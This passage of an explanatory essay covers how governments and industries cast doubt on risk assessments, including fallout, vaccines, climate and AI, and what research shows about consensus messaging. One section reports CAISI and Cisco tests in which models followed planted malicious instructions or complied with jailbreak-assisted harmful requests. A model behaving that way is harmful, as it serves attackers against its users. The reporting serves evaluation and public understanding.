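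The senders of those comments used simple templates. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to pick them out did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. In 2025 a consultant used CiviClick, an AI-assisted advocacy platform, in a campaign that sent over 20,000 comments against limits on gas appliances to southern California's air quality regulator. When the regulator's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they had not written any comments. The board rejected the limits seven to five, but gas companies and local politicians were also lobbying against them, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

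None of these cases concerned the regulation of AI itself. Federal agencies are also supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them, and earlier research found that mass comments have little measurable effect on final rules. They may have more influence on a board of local politicians. Tran and colleagues removed identical and nearly identical comments before counting, which is a common way to filter out mass campaigns. A language model can word every comment differently, so that filter would miss them.

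## Governments and security agencies as sources of doubt

A government has more direct ways to undermine a risk assessment than a company, which has to persuade other people that the evidence is weak. A government can make publishing the data a crime. It often owns the laboratories that produce the data and employs the scientists who can interpret them. Its security agencies can secretly run fake social media accounts with public money. If an international assessment body reaches a conclusion the government dislikes, the government can leave the body or appoint its own panel.

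Elections, courts and freedom-of-information laws limit these powers, but sometimes only after decades. Unlike cigarette makers, officials may also believe that national security requires them to mislead the public.

### Fallout and the Utah sheep

In January 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began exploding nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada. The AEC built the bombs, measured the fallout and told people downwind whether it was dangerous. In May 1953 its chairman, Gordon Dean, wrote in his diary that President Eisenhower wanted the public kept "confused" about fission and fusion. In a 1957 booklet the AEC advised people downwind, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

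After Kodak complained that fallout from nuclear tests was fogging its film, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) agreed to warn film manufacturers in advance where fallout was likely. It gave dairy farmers no such warning, although radioactive iodine was reaching children through milk. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published estimates of the iodine doses, and scientists used them to calculate that the tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers.

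*Bulloch v. United States* (D. Utah 1982) records that 11,710 sheep were grazing near the test site in the spring of 1953 and that 4,390 of them died, including 2,970 new lambs. At least two veterinarians who investigated for the government thought radiation had contributed to the deaths, but in January 1954 the AEC announced that it had not.

The ranchers sued and asked in written questions whether any investigator had disagreed with the AEC's report. The government answered that it was not aware of anyone who "now disagrees". By then, two of the three experts who had blamed radiation had withdrawn their opinions. The ranchers' lawyer accused the AEC of a cover-up. Judge Sherman Christensen found it hard to believe that scientists would lie about fallout when people in the same area were also at risk, and in 1956 he ruled for the government.

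Congressional hearings in 1979 uncovered signs that the government had held back evidence. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*, a House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the government had lied about the dangers of fallout. The ranchers alleged that the AEC had pressured witnesses and concealed experiments in which radiation caused injuries to unborn lambs similar to those in their own flocks. In 1982 Christensen cancelled his own judgment because of "fraud practiced upon the court" by government representatives. He found that some AEC representatives had wanted to discourage lawsuits because they thought the tests were too important to interrupt.

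An appeals court reversed Christensen's ruling in 1983, and the full court did so again in 1985. The judges held that the ranchers had not shown fraud on the court, which requires an attack on the judicial process itself, not just false or evasive statements by one side, so the ranchers never got their retrial. The reversal did not establish what had killed the sheep. The first investigators arrived after the carcasses were gone and had to examine survivors, which might have grazed outside the worst patches of fallout.

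Nearly 1,200 people who blamed fallout for their cancers sued the government, and in 1984 a judge found for the plaintiffs in ten of 24 test cases. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because the law protects the government from claims over this kind of policy decision. Congress apologised in 1990 and set up a compensation fund.

### Gofman and Tamplin

In the early 1960s the AEC asked John Gofman, a physician and biophysicist, to set up a biomedical division at its Livermore laboratory in California. In October 1969 he and his colleague Arthur Tamplin argued that the government's limit on public exposure was ten times too high. The limit allowed an average dose of 0.17 rads a year from the peaceful use of atomic energy. Over 30 years that adds up to about 5 rads. If each rad raises the cancer rate by 1%, and about 320,000 Americans die of cancer every year, then:

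extra cancers per year = 5 × 0.01 × 320,000 = 16,000

This calculation assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The AEC rejected the claim that its standards were inadequate in *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970). Defenders of the limit reasonably replied that reactors released far less radiation than it allowed, so the extra cancers were hypothetical. But if nobody needed such a high limit, lowering it would have caused little difficulty.

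The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* reports that the AEC removed the funding for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff and later threatened Gofman's $250,000 for cancer research. The National Cancer Institute rejected Gofman's application for replacement funding, and he left Livermore. One rejected application does not prove the magazine's claim that he was blacklisted. By then Gofman was also calling the licensing of nuclear plants murder, and an agency could object to that without wanting to suppress his calculations. *Human Radiation Experiments*, a guide to the Energy Department's records, refers readers to a conflicting account by John Totter, an AEC official who dealt with Gofman.

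Drug companies did something similar when they cancelled Robert Winkle's contracts after his results became inconvenient. But a heart specialist could look for money elsewhere more easily than a radiation researcher could, because the AEC paid for much of the country's radiation research.

The dispute still led to an independent assessment. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese writes in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that Gofman's testimony to the Senate in early 1970 helped bring about a new National Academy of Sciences committee on radiation. Calabrese has no reason to favor Gofman, since he rejects the assumption that there is no safe dose of radiation. In 1972 the committee estimated that exposure at the limit would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and called the limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the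 deaths, but they were right that the limit could come down. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC and give the promotion and regulation of nuclear power to separate agencies.

### Secret campaigns against a vaccine and a rare-earth plant

Unlike the AEC, which put its name on its reassurances, the US military hid its role in a campaign against Sinovac, the Chinese company whose Covid vaccine was the first that most Filipinos could get. Reuters revealed the campaign in June 2024 and reported that it had begun in the spring of 2020. It identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation, most of them created in the summer of 2020. The accounts told Filipinos not to trust a vaccine from the country where the virus came from. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military also spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine,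 which would put off many Muslims.

Officials saw this as an answer to Chinese propaganda, which had falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic. The Biden administration ordered the campaign to stop in the spring of 2021, and it ended by the middle of that year. In a 2024 letter to the Philippine government, which Reuters also obtained, the Pentagon admitted that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and efficacy and had made "some missteps".

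People had honest reasons to question how well the vaccine worked, since a Brazilian trial found that it prevented only about half of symptomatic cases. But an honest critic would have discussed both that trial and the vaccine's much better protection against severe illness, and would not have needed to pose as a Filipino.

The campaign's effect is unknown. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and the death toll was nearly 24,000, but vaccines were scarce and a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine had already damaged trust. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a wider set of covert pro-American accounts. Only 19% of them had more than 1,000 followers, and most posts received no more than a handful of likes. Even a small effect on a vaccination campaign can lead to deaths.

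China's supporters have used the same method against an industrial plant. In June 2022 the cybersecurity firm Mandiant reported that a network of thousands of fake accounts, which it called DRAGONBRIDGE, was attacking Lynas, an Australian company that processes rare earths. Rare earths go into magnets for electric cars and missiles, and China dominates the supply. Lynas planned a plant in Texas with Pentagon funding. Accounts posing as worried Texans warned that the plant would cause radioactive contamination and cancer, and posted in a Facebook group where people already opposed it.

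The accounts drew on a real dispute. Malaysians had protested for years about the slightly radioactive waste from a Lynas plant there, and Texans could reasonably ask where waste from a Texas plant would go. Mandiant did not identify who was behind the network, but in 2023 Meta linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

The network seems to have had little influence. Mandiant found few signs that real people engaged with the posts about Lynas. When Google closed more than 50,000 of the network's YouTube channels in 2022, 58% of them had no subscribers. By 2025 Lynas doubted that it would build the Texas plant, but it blamed unresolved terms with the US government.

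In both campaigns, a state used a health risk to attack a rival's product. Neither campaign targeted an assessment body, and both had small audiences, which is a reason not to exaggerate what fake accounts can do. However, platforms and journalists can measure only the operations they find, and they may have missed more skilful ones that reached more people.

### A replacement for the climate assessors

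The US government has recently attacked climate assessments openly. Since 2009, its limits on greenhouse gases from cars had rested on the "endangerment finding", the EPA's conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare. In 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump tried to repeal the limits by disputing that conclusion and by arguing that the law gave the EPA no power to act on it.

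That spring, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers for a Climate Working Group: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All had academic credentials and were known for criticizing mainstream climate science or policy. In a report written in about two months, they accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that climate models exaggerate the warming and that the economic damage would be smaller than most people think. The Energy Department published the report on 29 July 2025. The same day, the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding and cited the group's work in support.

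The group was right that studies had often relied on a scenario with very high emissions that now looks unlikely, and that extra carbon dioxide helps some plants grow, but mainstream scientists had already published both points. In September, more than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the group of selecting convenient evidence and misrepresenting the literature. Ben Santer, whom Frederick Seitz had accused of deception in 1996, said the group had cited his research to support a conclusion that the research contradicted. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded the same month that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

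A tobacco company had to find sympathetic scientists and hope that officials would listen to them, whereas Wright could give the five people he chose a government title, and the EPA could cite them within hours. If they had published the same arguments as private citizens, the EPA would have had more trouble presenting those arguments as an official review.

Two advocacy organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced and to work in public. Wright dissolved the group in September. On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had broken that law.

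After the ruling, the EPA still repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February, this time arguing that the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to regulate car emissions to address global climate change. The agency said it was not relying on the working group's report. States, health organizations and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. Because the EPA had given up the scientific argument, the scientists' rebuttal was largely irrelevant to the legal case.

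The administration also withdrew from existing assessments. In April 2025 it dismissed the nearly 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, which federal law requires. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, including the IPCC. American scientists can still write for the IPCC if someone other than the US government nominates them, and the panel can publish without the United States. But the US government gave up its part in approving the IPCC's summaries and can now dismiss them as other countries' work.

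### How governments received the AI assessments

Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. A year later the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, although the US Department of Commerce had been named on the first. Yoshua Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts and then refused to sign.

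They gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether they disliked the findings or only the idea of an international report. The refusal did not change the text, because the experts who wrote it had full control over its content, as Bengio and colleagues explain.

The United States gave reasons for opposing the UN's AI panel. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But when the Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence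 Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). AP (2026) reports that she also objected to the "non-transparent" selection of members and to giving authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

None of these objections concerned the evidence, since the panel had not published any. The complaint about authority was weak because the panel can only write reports, but the complaint about selection was stronger. Although three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, governments could vote only on the whole list. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom it accused of close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

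The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that those countries wanted governments to have a way to guide the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. So several governments besides the American one have tried to shape the panel or raised doubts about it.

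The table sets the American position beside China's.

| Date | Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | UN creates the panel | Did not block the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Declined to back it | Backed it |
| February 2026 | UN appoints the panel's members | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| September 2026 | Security Council debate on AI | Opposed global governance of AI | Called for limits and close cooperation |
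| November 2026 | Russian draft resolution on AI at the UN | Objected | Voted in favour |

China has its own interests, since a country that trails in AI gains when others share the technology and the leader accepts limits. Its representative asked the UN panel to treat "capacity-building", or helping developing countries acquire the technology, as a core issue. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China is also building its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China can also endorse an assessment without supplying any test results for it.

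A government can oppose a UN text without opposing science, as the November vote illustrates. A UN committee approved Russia's draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while CNews and Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) give 42. The European Union objected to the draft although it had welcomed the scientific panel. According to CNews, the main disagreements were over sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolizing AI.

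The American government has also rejected alternatives outside the UN. In June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed the "myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or China's new organization, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This dispute is about who should make decisions, not about the evidence.

### "Hoax"

On 14 September 2026 Trump disputed the risk itself, writing that the idea of AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" and compared the warnings to those about climate change. He was responding to calls from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for more government oversight. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of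 the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. He told Huang that critics of AI were helping people who did not want it to succeed, and that those people "could also be China", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026).

Trump offered no evidence of a conspiracy. Nobody can show that AI will take over the world, so he could fairly have called that prediction speculative. But "all other things bad" would include the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened. The New Republic's hostile article *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points out that Trump had spent millions of dollars on shares in technology companies. But he had also favoured rapid AI development throughout his second term, so money may not have been his motive for the claim.

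Johnston found that around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Here a state attacked people who warn of AI risks, but it did so openly, under its own name.

The government's later actions fit poorly with the word "hoax", since they would have little purpose if the dangers were entirely invented. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

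Trump did not retract the remark, however. The accord is voluntary, and on the day he signed it he promised never to "stifle" AI. He may take some risks seriously and reject only the regulation that others propose to address them. In that case he used the word "hoax" to argue about policy, but listeners would reasonably have taken it as a claim about the evidence.

### American tests of Chinese models

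A government can reject other people's assessments, but it can also publish its own and choose what to test. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models to see whether they repeated Communist Party talking points.

That September CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones and reported large differences:

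- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.
- When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

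CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models performed worse, especially at programming and cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused CAISI of demonizing DeepSeek. He argued that CAISI had found no hidden code or secret transfer of data, and that people can bypass the safeguards of any model they can download and alter. His second point has some support. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on several models. Their attacks succeeded every time against DeepSeek's R1, but also 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model that anyone can download. They succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. These results confirm that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but suggest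 that this weakness was not specific to Chinese models.

CAISI's political instructions affected what it looked for, but they do not make its measurements wrong. A test for Chinese propaganda cannot show whether American models have biases of their own. Lutnick's conclusion about "foreign AI" also went beyond the evidence, which came from tests of one company's products.

CAISI also tests American models under agreements with their developers. It published reports on two of them in 2024, under its old name, but much of what it has learned since remains confidential. If it published detailed results mainly for Chinese models, even accurate results could mislead readers, as they did the policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation. Readers could overestimate the danger of Chinese models and become too confident in American ones.

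### How a state could secretly undermine an AI assessment

All these American and Chinese positions on AI are public. There is no public evidence that a government or security agency has secretly sabotaged either of the shared AI risk assessments. The government accounts Johnston found in his study of the September backlash were openly official, so the study is not evidence of secret sabotage. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the Sinovac campaign remained secret for about three years after it ended, and the sheep ranchers waited more than two decades for signs of a cover-up.

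A security agency could most easily do harm by withholding classified tests. Only people who know how nuclear weapons work can judge whether a chatbot's answers would help someone build one, and they cannot publish the correct answers. Since 2024, specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Anthropic's models for this reason. If such an agency found a serious danger in a model that the armed forces wanted to use, and kept the result secret, a shared assessment written in good faith would describe the risk as uncertain. An agency can have people prosecuted for leaking, whereas Addison Yeaman's company had to rely on its employees' loyalty to keep the nicotine research secret.

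An agency could also release only the results it liked. Its scientists might know that the withheld results pointed the opposite way, but they could not legally say so. In October 2002, for example, before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of the country's weapons and then a public version that left out many of the caveats. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the public version had misrepresented what the agencies thought. Officials made the Iraqi threat look more certain than it was, but they could use the same method to make an AI risk look doubtful.

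Covert amplification would take an agency the least effort, because real critics already supply the arguments. The agency could use fake accounts to spread a weak attack on METR or Bengio until journalists noticed it. The critic might never know that the agency was involved. A foreign state could also amplify exaggerated warnings in the hope that a rival would slow its AI development. Judging by the known campaigns, most fake accounts would reach almost nobody, so the method would probably depend on a well-known person repeating the message.

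Withholding test results is more dangerous than publicly attacking an assessment, because an assessment body can respond to an attack but cannot take into account results it has never seen. Withholding would work less well if another government had tested the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute has early access to many American models and publishes some of its results, so an American agency could not count on keeping a danger secret.

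## What doubt does to opinion and policy, and which messages counter it

In 1958 Gallup found that 44% of Americans believed smoking caused cancer. By 1968, 78% did, although the tobacco companies disputed the link throughout. The law changed more slowly. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966, but it did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009. An industry can fail to persuade the public and still face only weak regulation for decades, so a doubt campaign's effects on belief and on law need separate evidence.

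### How people judge whether experts agree

Most people cannot check the evidence on a hazard, so they rely on what experts seem to think. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action*, found that Americans who thought climate scientists disagreed were less likely to support climate policy. McCright, Dunlap and Xiao (2013) largely confirmed this with a national survey from March 2012. But surveys like these cannot show which opinion came first. Someone who dislikes carbon taxes may decide the science is weak, and McCright and his colleagues found that people's politics also influenced how much agreement they perceived among scientists.

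Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who hears about the disagreement. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what respondents heard about how much scientists agreed. Hearing of even a small sceptical minority lowered support for dealing with an environmental problem. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that people assume experts agree until told otherwise. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that a stronger consensus will not raise support "unless skeptical voices become almost silent".

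On average, people guess that about 67% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming, according to the *Consensus Handbook*, a guide by researchers who favour publicizing the true figure of about 97%. A successful doubt campaign would produce a gap like this, but some of the gap might exist without any campaign, because people who are unsure of a percentage also tend to avoid extreme guesses.

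### False balance

Journalists can make experts look divided without a campaigner's help, by quoting one from each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all the experts agree. Koehler (2016) tested its effect in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He showed 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements and were split on the other two. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The test was unusually hard because every participant saw the exact percentages. About half also read one comment from each side.

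Participants who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. This happened almost entirely on the statements where the economists did agree. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.028). In three similar experiments with film reviews, the effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations. It was largest when participants had to rate each review excerpt, which required them to read it.

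Koehler chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings, and he mainly measured what people thought the experts believed. A clear statement of the consensus also seems to help with climate change, which is a harder subject. In experiments described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, such a statement reduced the weight readers gave to climate deniers.

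American newspapers used to cover global warming in this balanced way. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles from 1988 to 2002, about a sixth of those on the subject in four leading newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans were causing the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human influence and to the idea that the warming was entirely natural. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized human influence, 6% presented only human influence, and 6% emphasized doubt about it.

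Boykoff and Boykoff counted articles but did not study readers. The blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objected that polls had repeatedly shown Americans accepting the science despite the coverage. The article counts and the polls are compatible, since a person may believe in global warming and still think scientists are arguing about it.

The coverage later improved, but the political division over climate change persisted, whatever part false balance had played in starting it. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* covers 4,856 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and Grist reported that 90% of them represented the consensus accurately. Yet Rode and colleagues (2021) cite a 2020 poll in which climate change divided the parties more than any other topic, and only 21% of Republicans called it a top priority.

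### From assessment to law

The time between a strong risk assessment and a binding rule varies a great deal from one hazard to another.

| Hazard | Early assessment | First binding US rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Surgeon General, 1964 | Warning on packets, 1966 (2 years) | Food and Drug Administration gains power over cigarettes, 2009 (45 years) |
| CFCs | National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | Ban in most spray cans, 1978 (2 years) | Montreal Protocol takes effect, 1989 (13 years) |
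| Greenhouse gases | IPCC, 1990 | Limits for new cars, 2010 (20 years) | EPA repeals the finding behind the limits, 2026 |

The length of a delay depends partly on when one starts counting. The EPA limited lead in petrol 48 years after Yandell Henderson's warning of 1925 and eight years after Clair Patterson's estimate of 1965.

Doubt also cannot explain all of these delays. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, many of them were addicted, and tobacco farmers had powerful allies in Congress. Japan's government owned the country's cigarette monopoly until 1985, so it had its own reason to delay. CFCs were used in a limited range of products, and DuPont could hope to sell the replacements, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Based on cost alone, one would expect governments to deal with CFCs first, even if nobody had disputed the science on CFCs or fossil fuels.

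Few researchers have tried to separate the campaigns' effect on public opinion from other influences. In 2012, Robert Brulle and two colleagues combined 74 surveys of Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. The state of the economy and signals from political leaders had the largest effects on concern. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had none.

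During this period, the share of Americans who thought the planet had been warming fell from 78% in July 2006 to 57% in October 2009, with no comparable change in the science (Millner and Ollivier, 2015). A recession and a fight in Congress over a climate bill fit the timing of this drop better than the doubt campaign, which had been running since 1989. However, if the campaign had first persuaded politicians, who then persuaded voters, its effect would appear under Brulle's method as an effect of the politicians.

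A bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions narrowly passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying had lowered its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. This is one of the few estimates of how organized opposition affected a climate law, but it measures the effect of lobbying, not doubt, since a lobbyist may accept the science and argue only about the cost to a senator's home state.

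### Consensus messages and inoculation

If doubt works by making experts look divided, one way to counter it is to tell people how much experts agree, which researchers call consensus messaging. Another is inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading technique before they meet it, so that it persuades them less. The warning usually comes with a weakened example of the technique and a rebuttal, much as a vaccine contains a weakened virus.

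*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) tested a consensus message and a misleading message in an online experiment with 2,167 Americans. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, read one or more messages, and then estimated it again. The consensus message gave the figure as 97%. The misleading message was a real petition, which claims that more than 31,000 American scientists see no evidence of a coming climate catastrophe.

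A short inoculation warned that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided. A longer one added that fewer than 1% of the petition's signers had a background in climate science, and that the names on it included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

| What participants read, in order | Change in estimated agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (a word puzzle) | +0.4 |
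| Consensus message | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| Consensus message, petition | −0.5 |
| Consensus message, short inoculation, petition | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, long inoculation, petition | +12.7 |

The petition completely cancelled the effect of the consensus message. One inoculation preserved a third of that effect, and the other preserved two-thirds. Republicans who read the consensus message and then the petition finished 8 points below where they had started, but both inoculations also worked on Republicans. The results for Republicans are less certain because only 390 took part, spread over six groups.

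The design favoured the inoculations in two ways. Both inoculations repeated that scientists agree, so part of their benefit may have come from participants hearing the consensus twice. The longer one also rebutted the exact petition participants were about to read, whereas a health agency or assessment body seldom knows exactly which claim it will face.

Cook (2016) dealt with the second problem in *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The next year, he published an experiment with Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker that used an old cigarette advertisement to explain the trick of presenting unqualified people as experts. Reading the petition's claims made supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans are warming the planet, unless they had been given this explanation first. If this result holds up, people who learn how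 one industry used a trick can recognize it in another.

Inoculation did much less in a larger test. In 2024 Tobia Spampatti and colleagues tried six inoculations, including a consensus message and reasons to trust climate scientists, on 6,816 people in 12 countries, then showed them real disinformation about climate science and policy. The disinformation lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and made feelings about climate action more negative by 0.33, and the inoculations prevented almost none of this. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Van der Linden and colleagues measured people's estimates of a number they had just read, which are easier to change than their beliefs about the climate.

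### Whether better estimates change minds

When nobody argues against them, consensus messages also raise people's perception of agreement among scientists more than their belief in the facts. Across 43 experiments, most of them on climate change and genetically modified food, a single message raised perceived agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12.

Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest international test of telling people how much climate scientists agree about climate change, with 10,527 participants in 27 countries. The message corrected estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and strengthened beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but it had no direct effect on support for public action. Telling some participants that 88% of climate scientists also consider climate change a crisis had no additional effect. The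 message worked better on right-leaning people and those with little trust in climate scientists.

Supporters of consensus messaging call perceived scientific agreement a "gateway belief". They think a better estimate of what scientists believe strengthens a person's own beliefs, which then increases support for action. Kahan's *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) reanalysed data from an earlier experiment by van der Linden and others. People who read the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs or support for policy. The dispute is partly about whether a chain of small indirect effects matters when the overall difference is too small to detect.

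In a national experiment with 1,329 Americans in July 2014, Bolsen and Druckman found that politicizing the science undermined a consensus statement for nearly all partisans.

The effects also fade. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood surveyed the same Americans several times and reported in 2022 that articles on climate science made people's beliefs more accurate, but that the gains soon disappeared. Reading a sceptical opinion article could also undo them. Inoculation may last longer. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported from five experiments with 11,759 participants that written and video inoculations could still work after a month, and that reminders helped. But doubt campaigns can run for decades, so an agency would have to keep repeating the warning.

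### What Americans think about AI risk

Several pollsters questioned Americans about AI after the online backlash of September 2026 began. Their results depend heavily on the question.

| Poll | Subject and answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| | "About right" | 27% |
| | "Too slow" | 8% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
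| ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, October | "High risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| | "High risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |

People can quote the 73% from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to show that the public is terrified, or the 33% from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* to show that fear of extinction is a minority view. The two figures are compatible, because a person can be concerned about something without thinking the risk is high. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

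The backlash had clearly not persuaded most people to stop worrying, though it may have had some effect, since nobody knows what the polls would have shown without it. Party differences may matter more in the long run. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. If voters follow political leaders on AI as Brulle found they did on the climate, President Trump's use of the word "hoax" could widen this gap more than any front group could.

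Worry about AI has not yet produced strict rules. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Companies that oppose regulation may therefore gain more from influencing a few senators than from changing public opinion about the risk.

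Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Readers were more concerned about these present harms throughout. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, so they cannot rule out that years of such coverage would draw legislators' attention away from present harms.

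### Messages when experts disagree

Consensus messaging requires agreement among experts, but AI researchers give very different probabilities of a catastrophe. Anyone describing these estimates honestly would have to admit that experts disagree. If Aklin and Urpelainen are right, that admission would lower support for action.

Koehler's results suggest that quoting both sides is fair when experts are divided but creates false balance when they largely agree. On the statements that divided the economists, reading a comment from each side hardly changed how much agreement people saw. A newspaper that quotes two AI researchers who disagree about extinction gives a roughly accurate picture. It would mislead readers if it gave equal space to someone who denied that AI agents had ever broken into a company's computers.

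The effect of uncertainty also depends on its form. In a 2020 review of earlier studies, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that news of experts disagreeing tends to reduce people's trust or belief, while a numerical range or probability usually does not. The IPCC can therefore admit a lot of uncertainty about future warming without losing much public trust, because its authors agree on the range. Experts on extreme AI risks would have to agree on a range before they could do the same.

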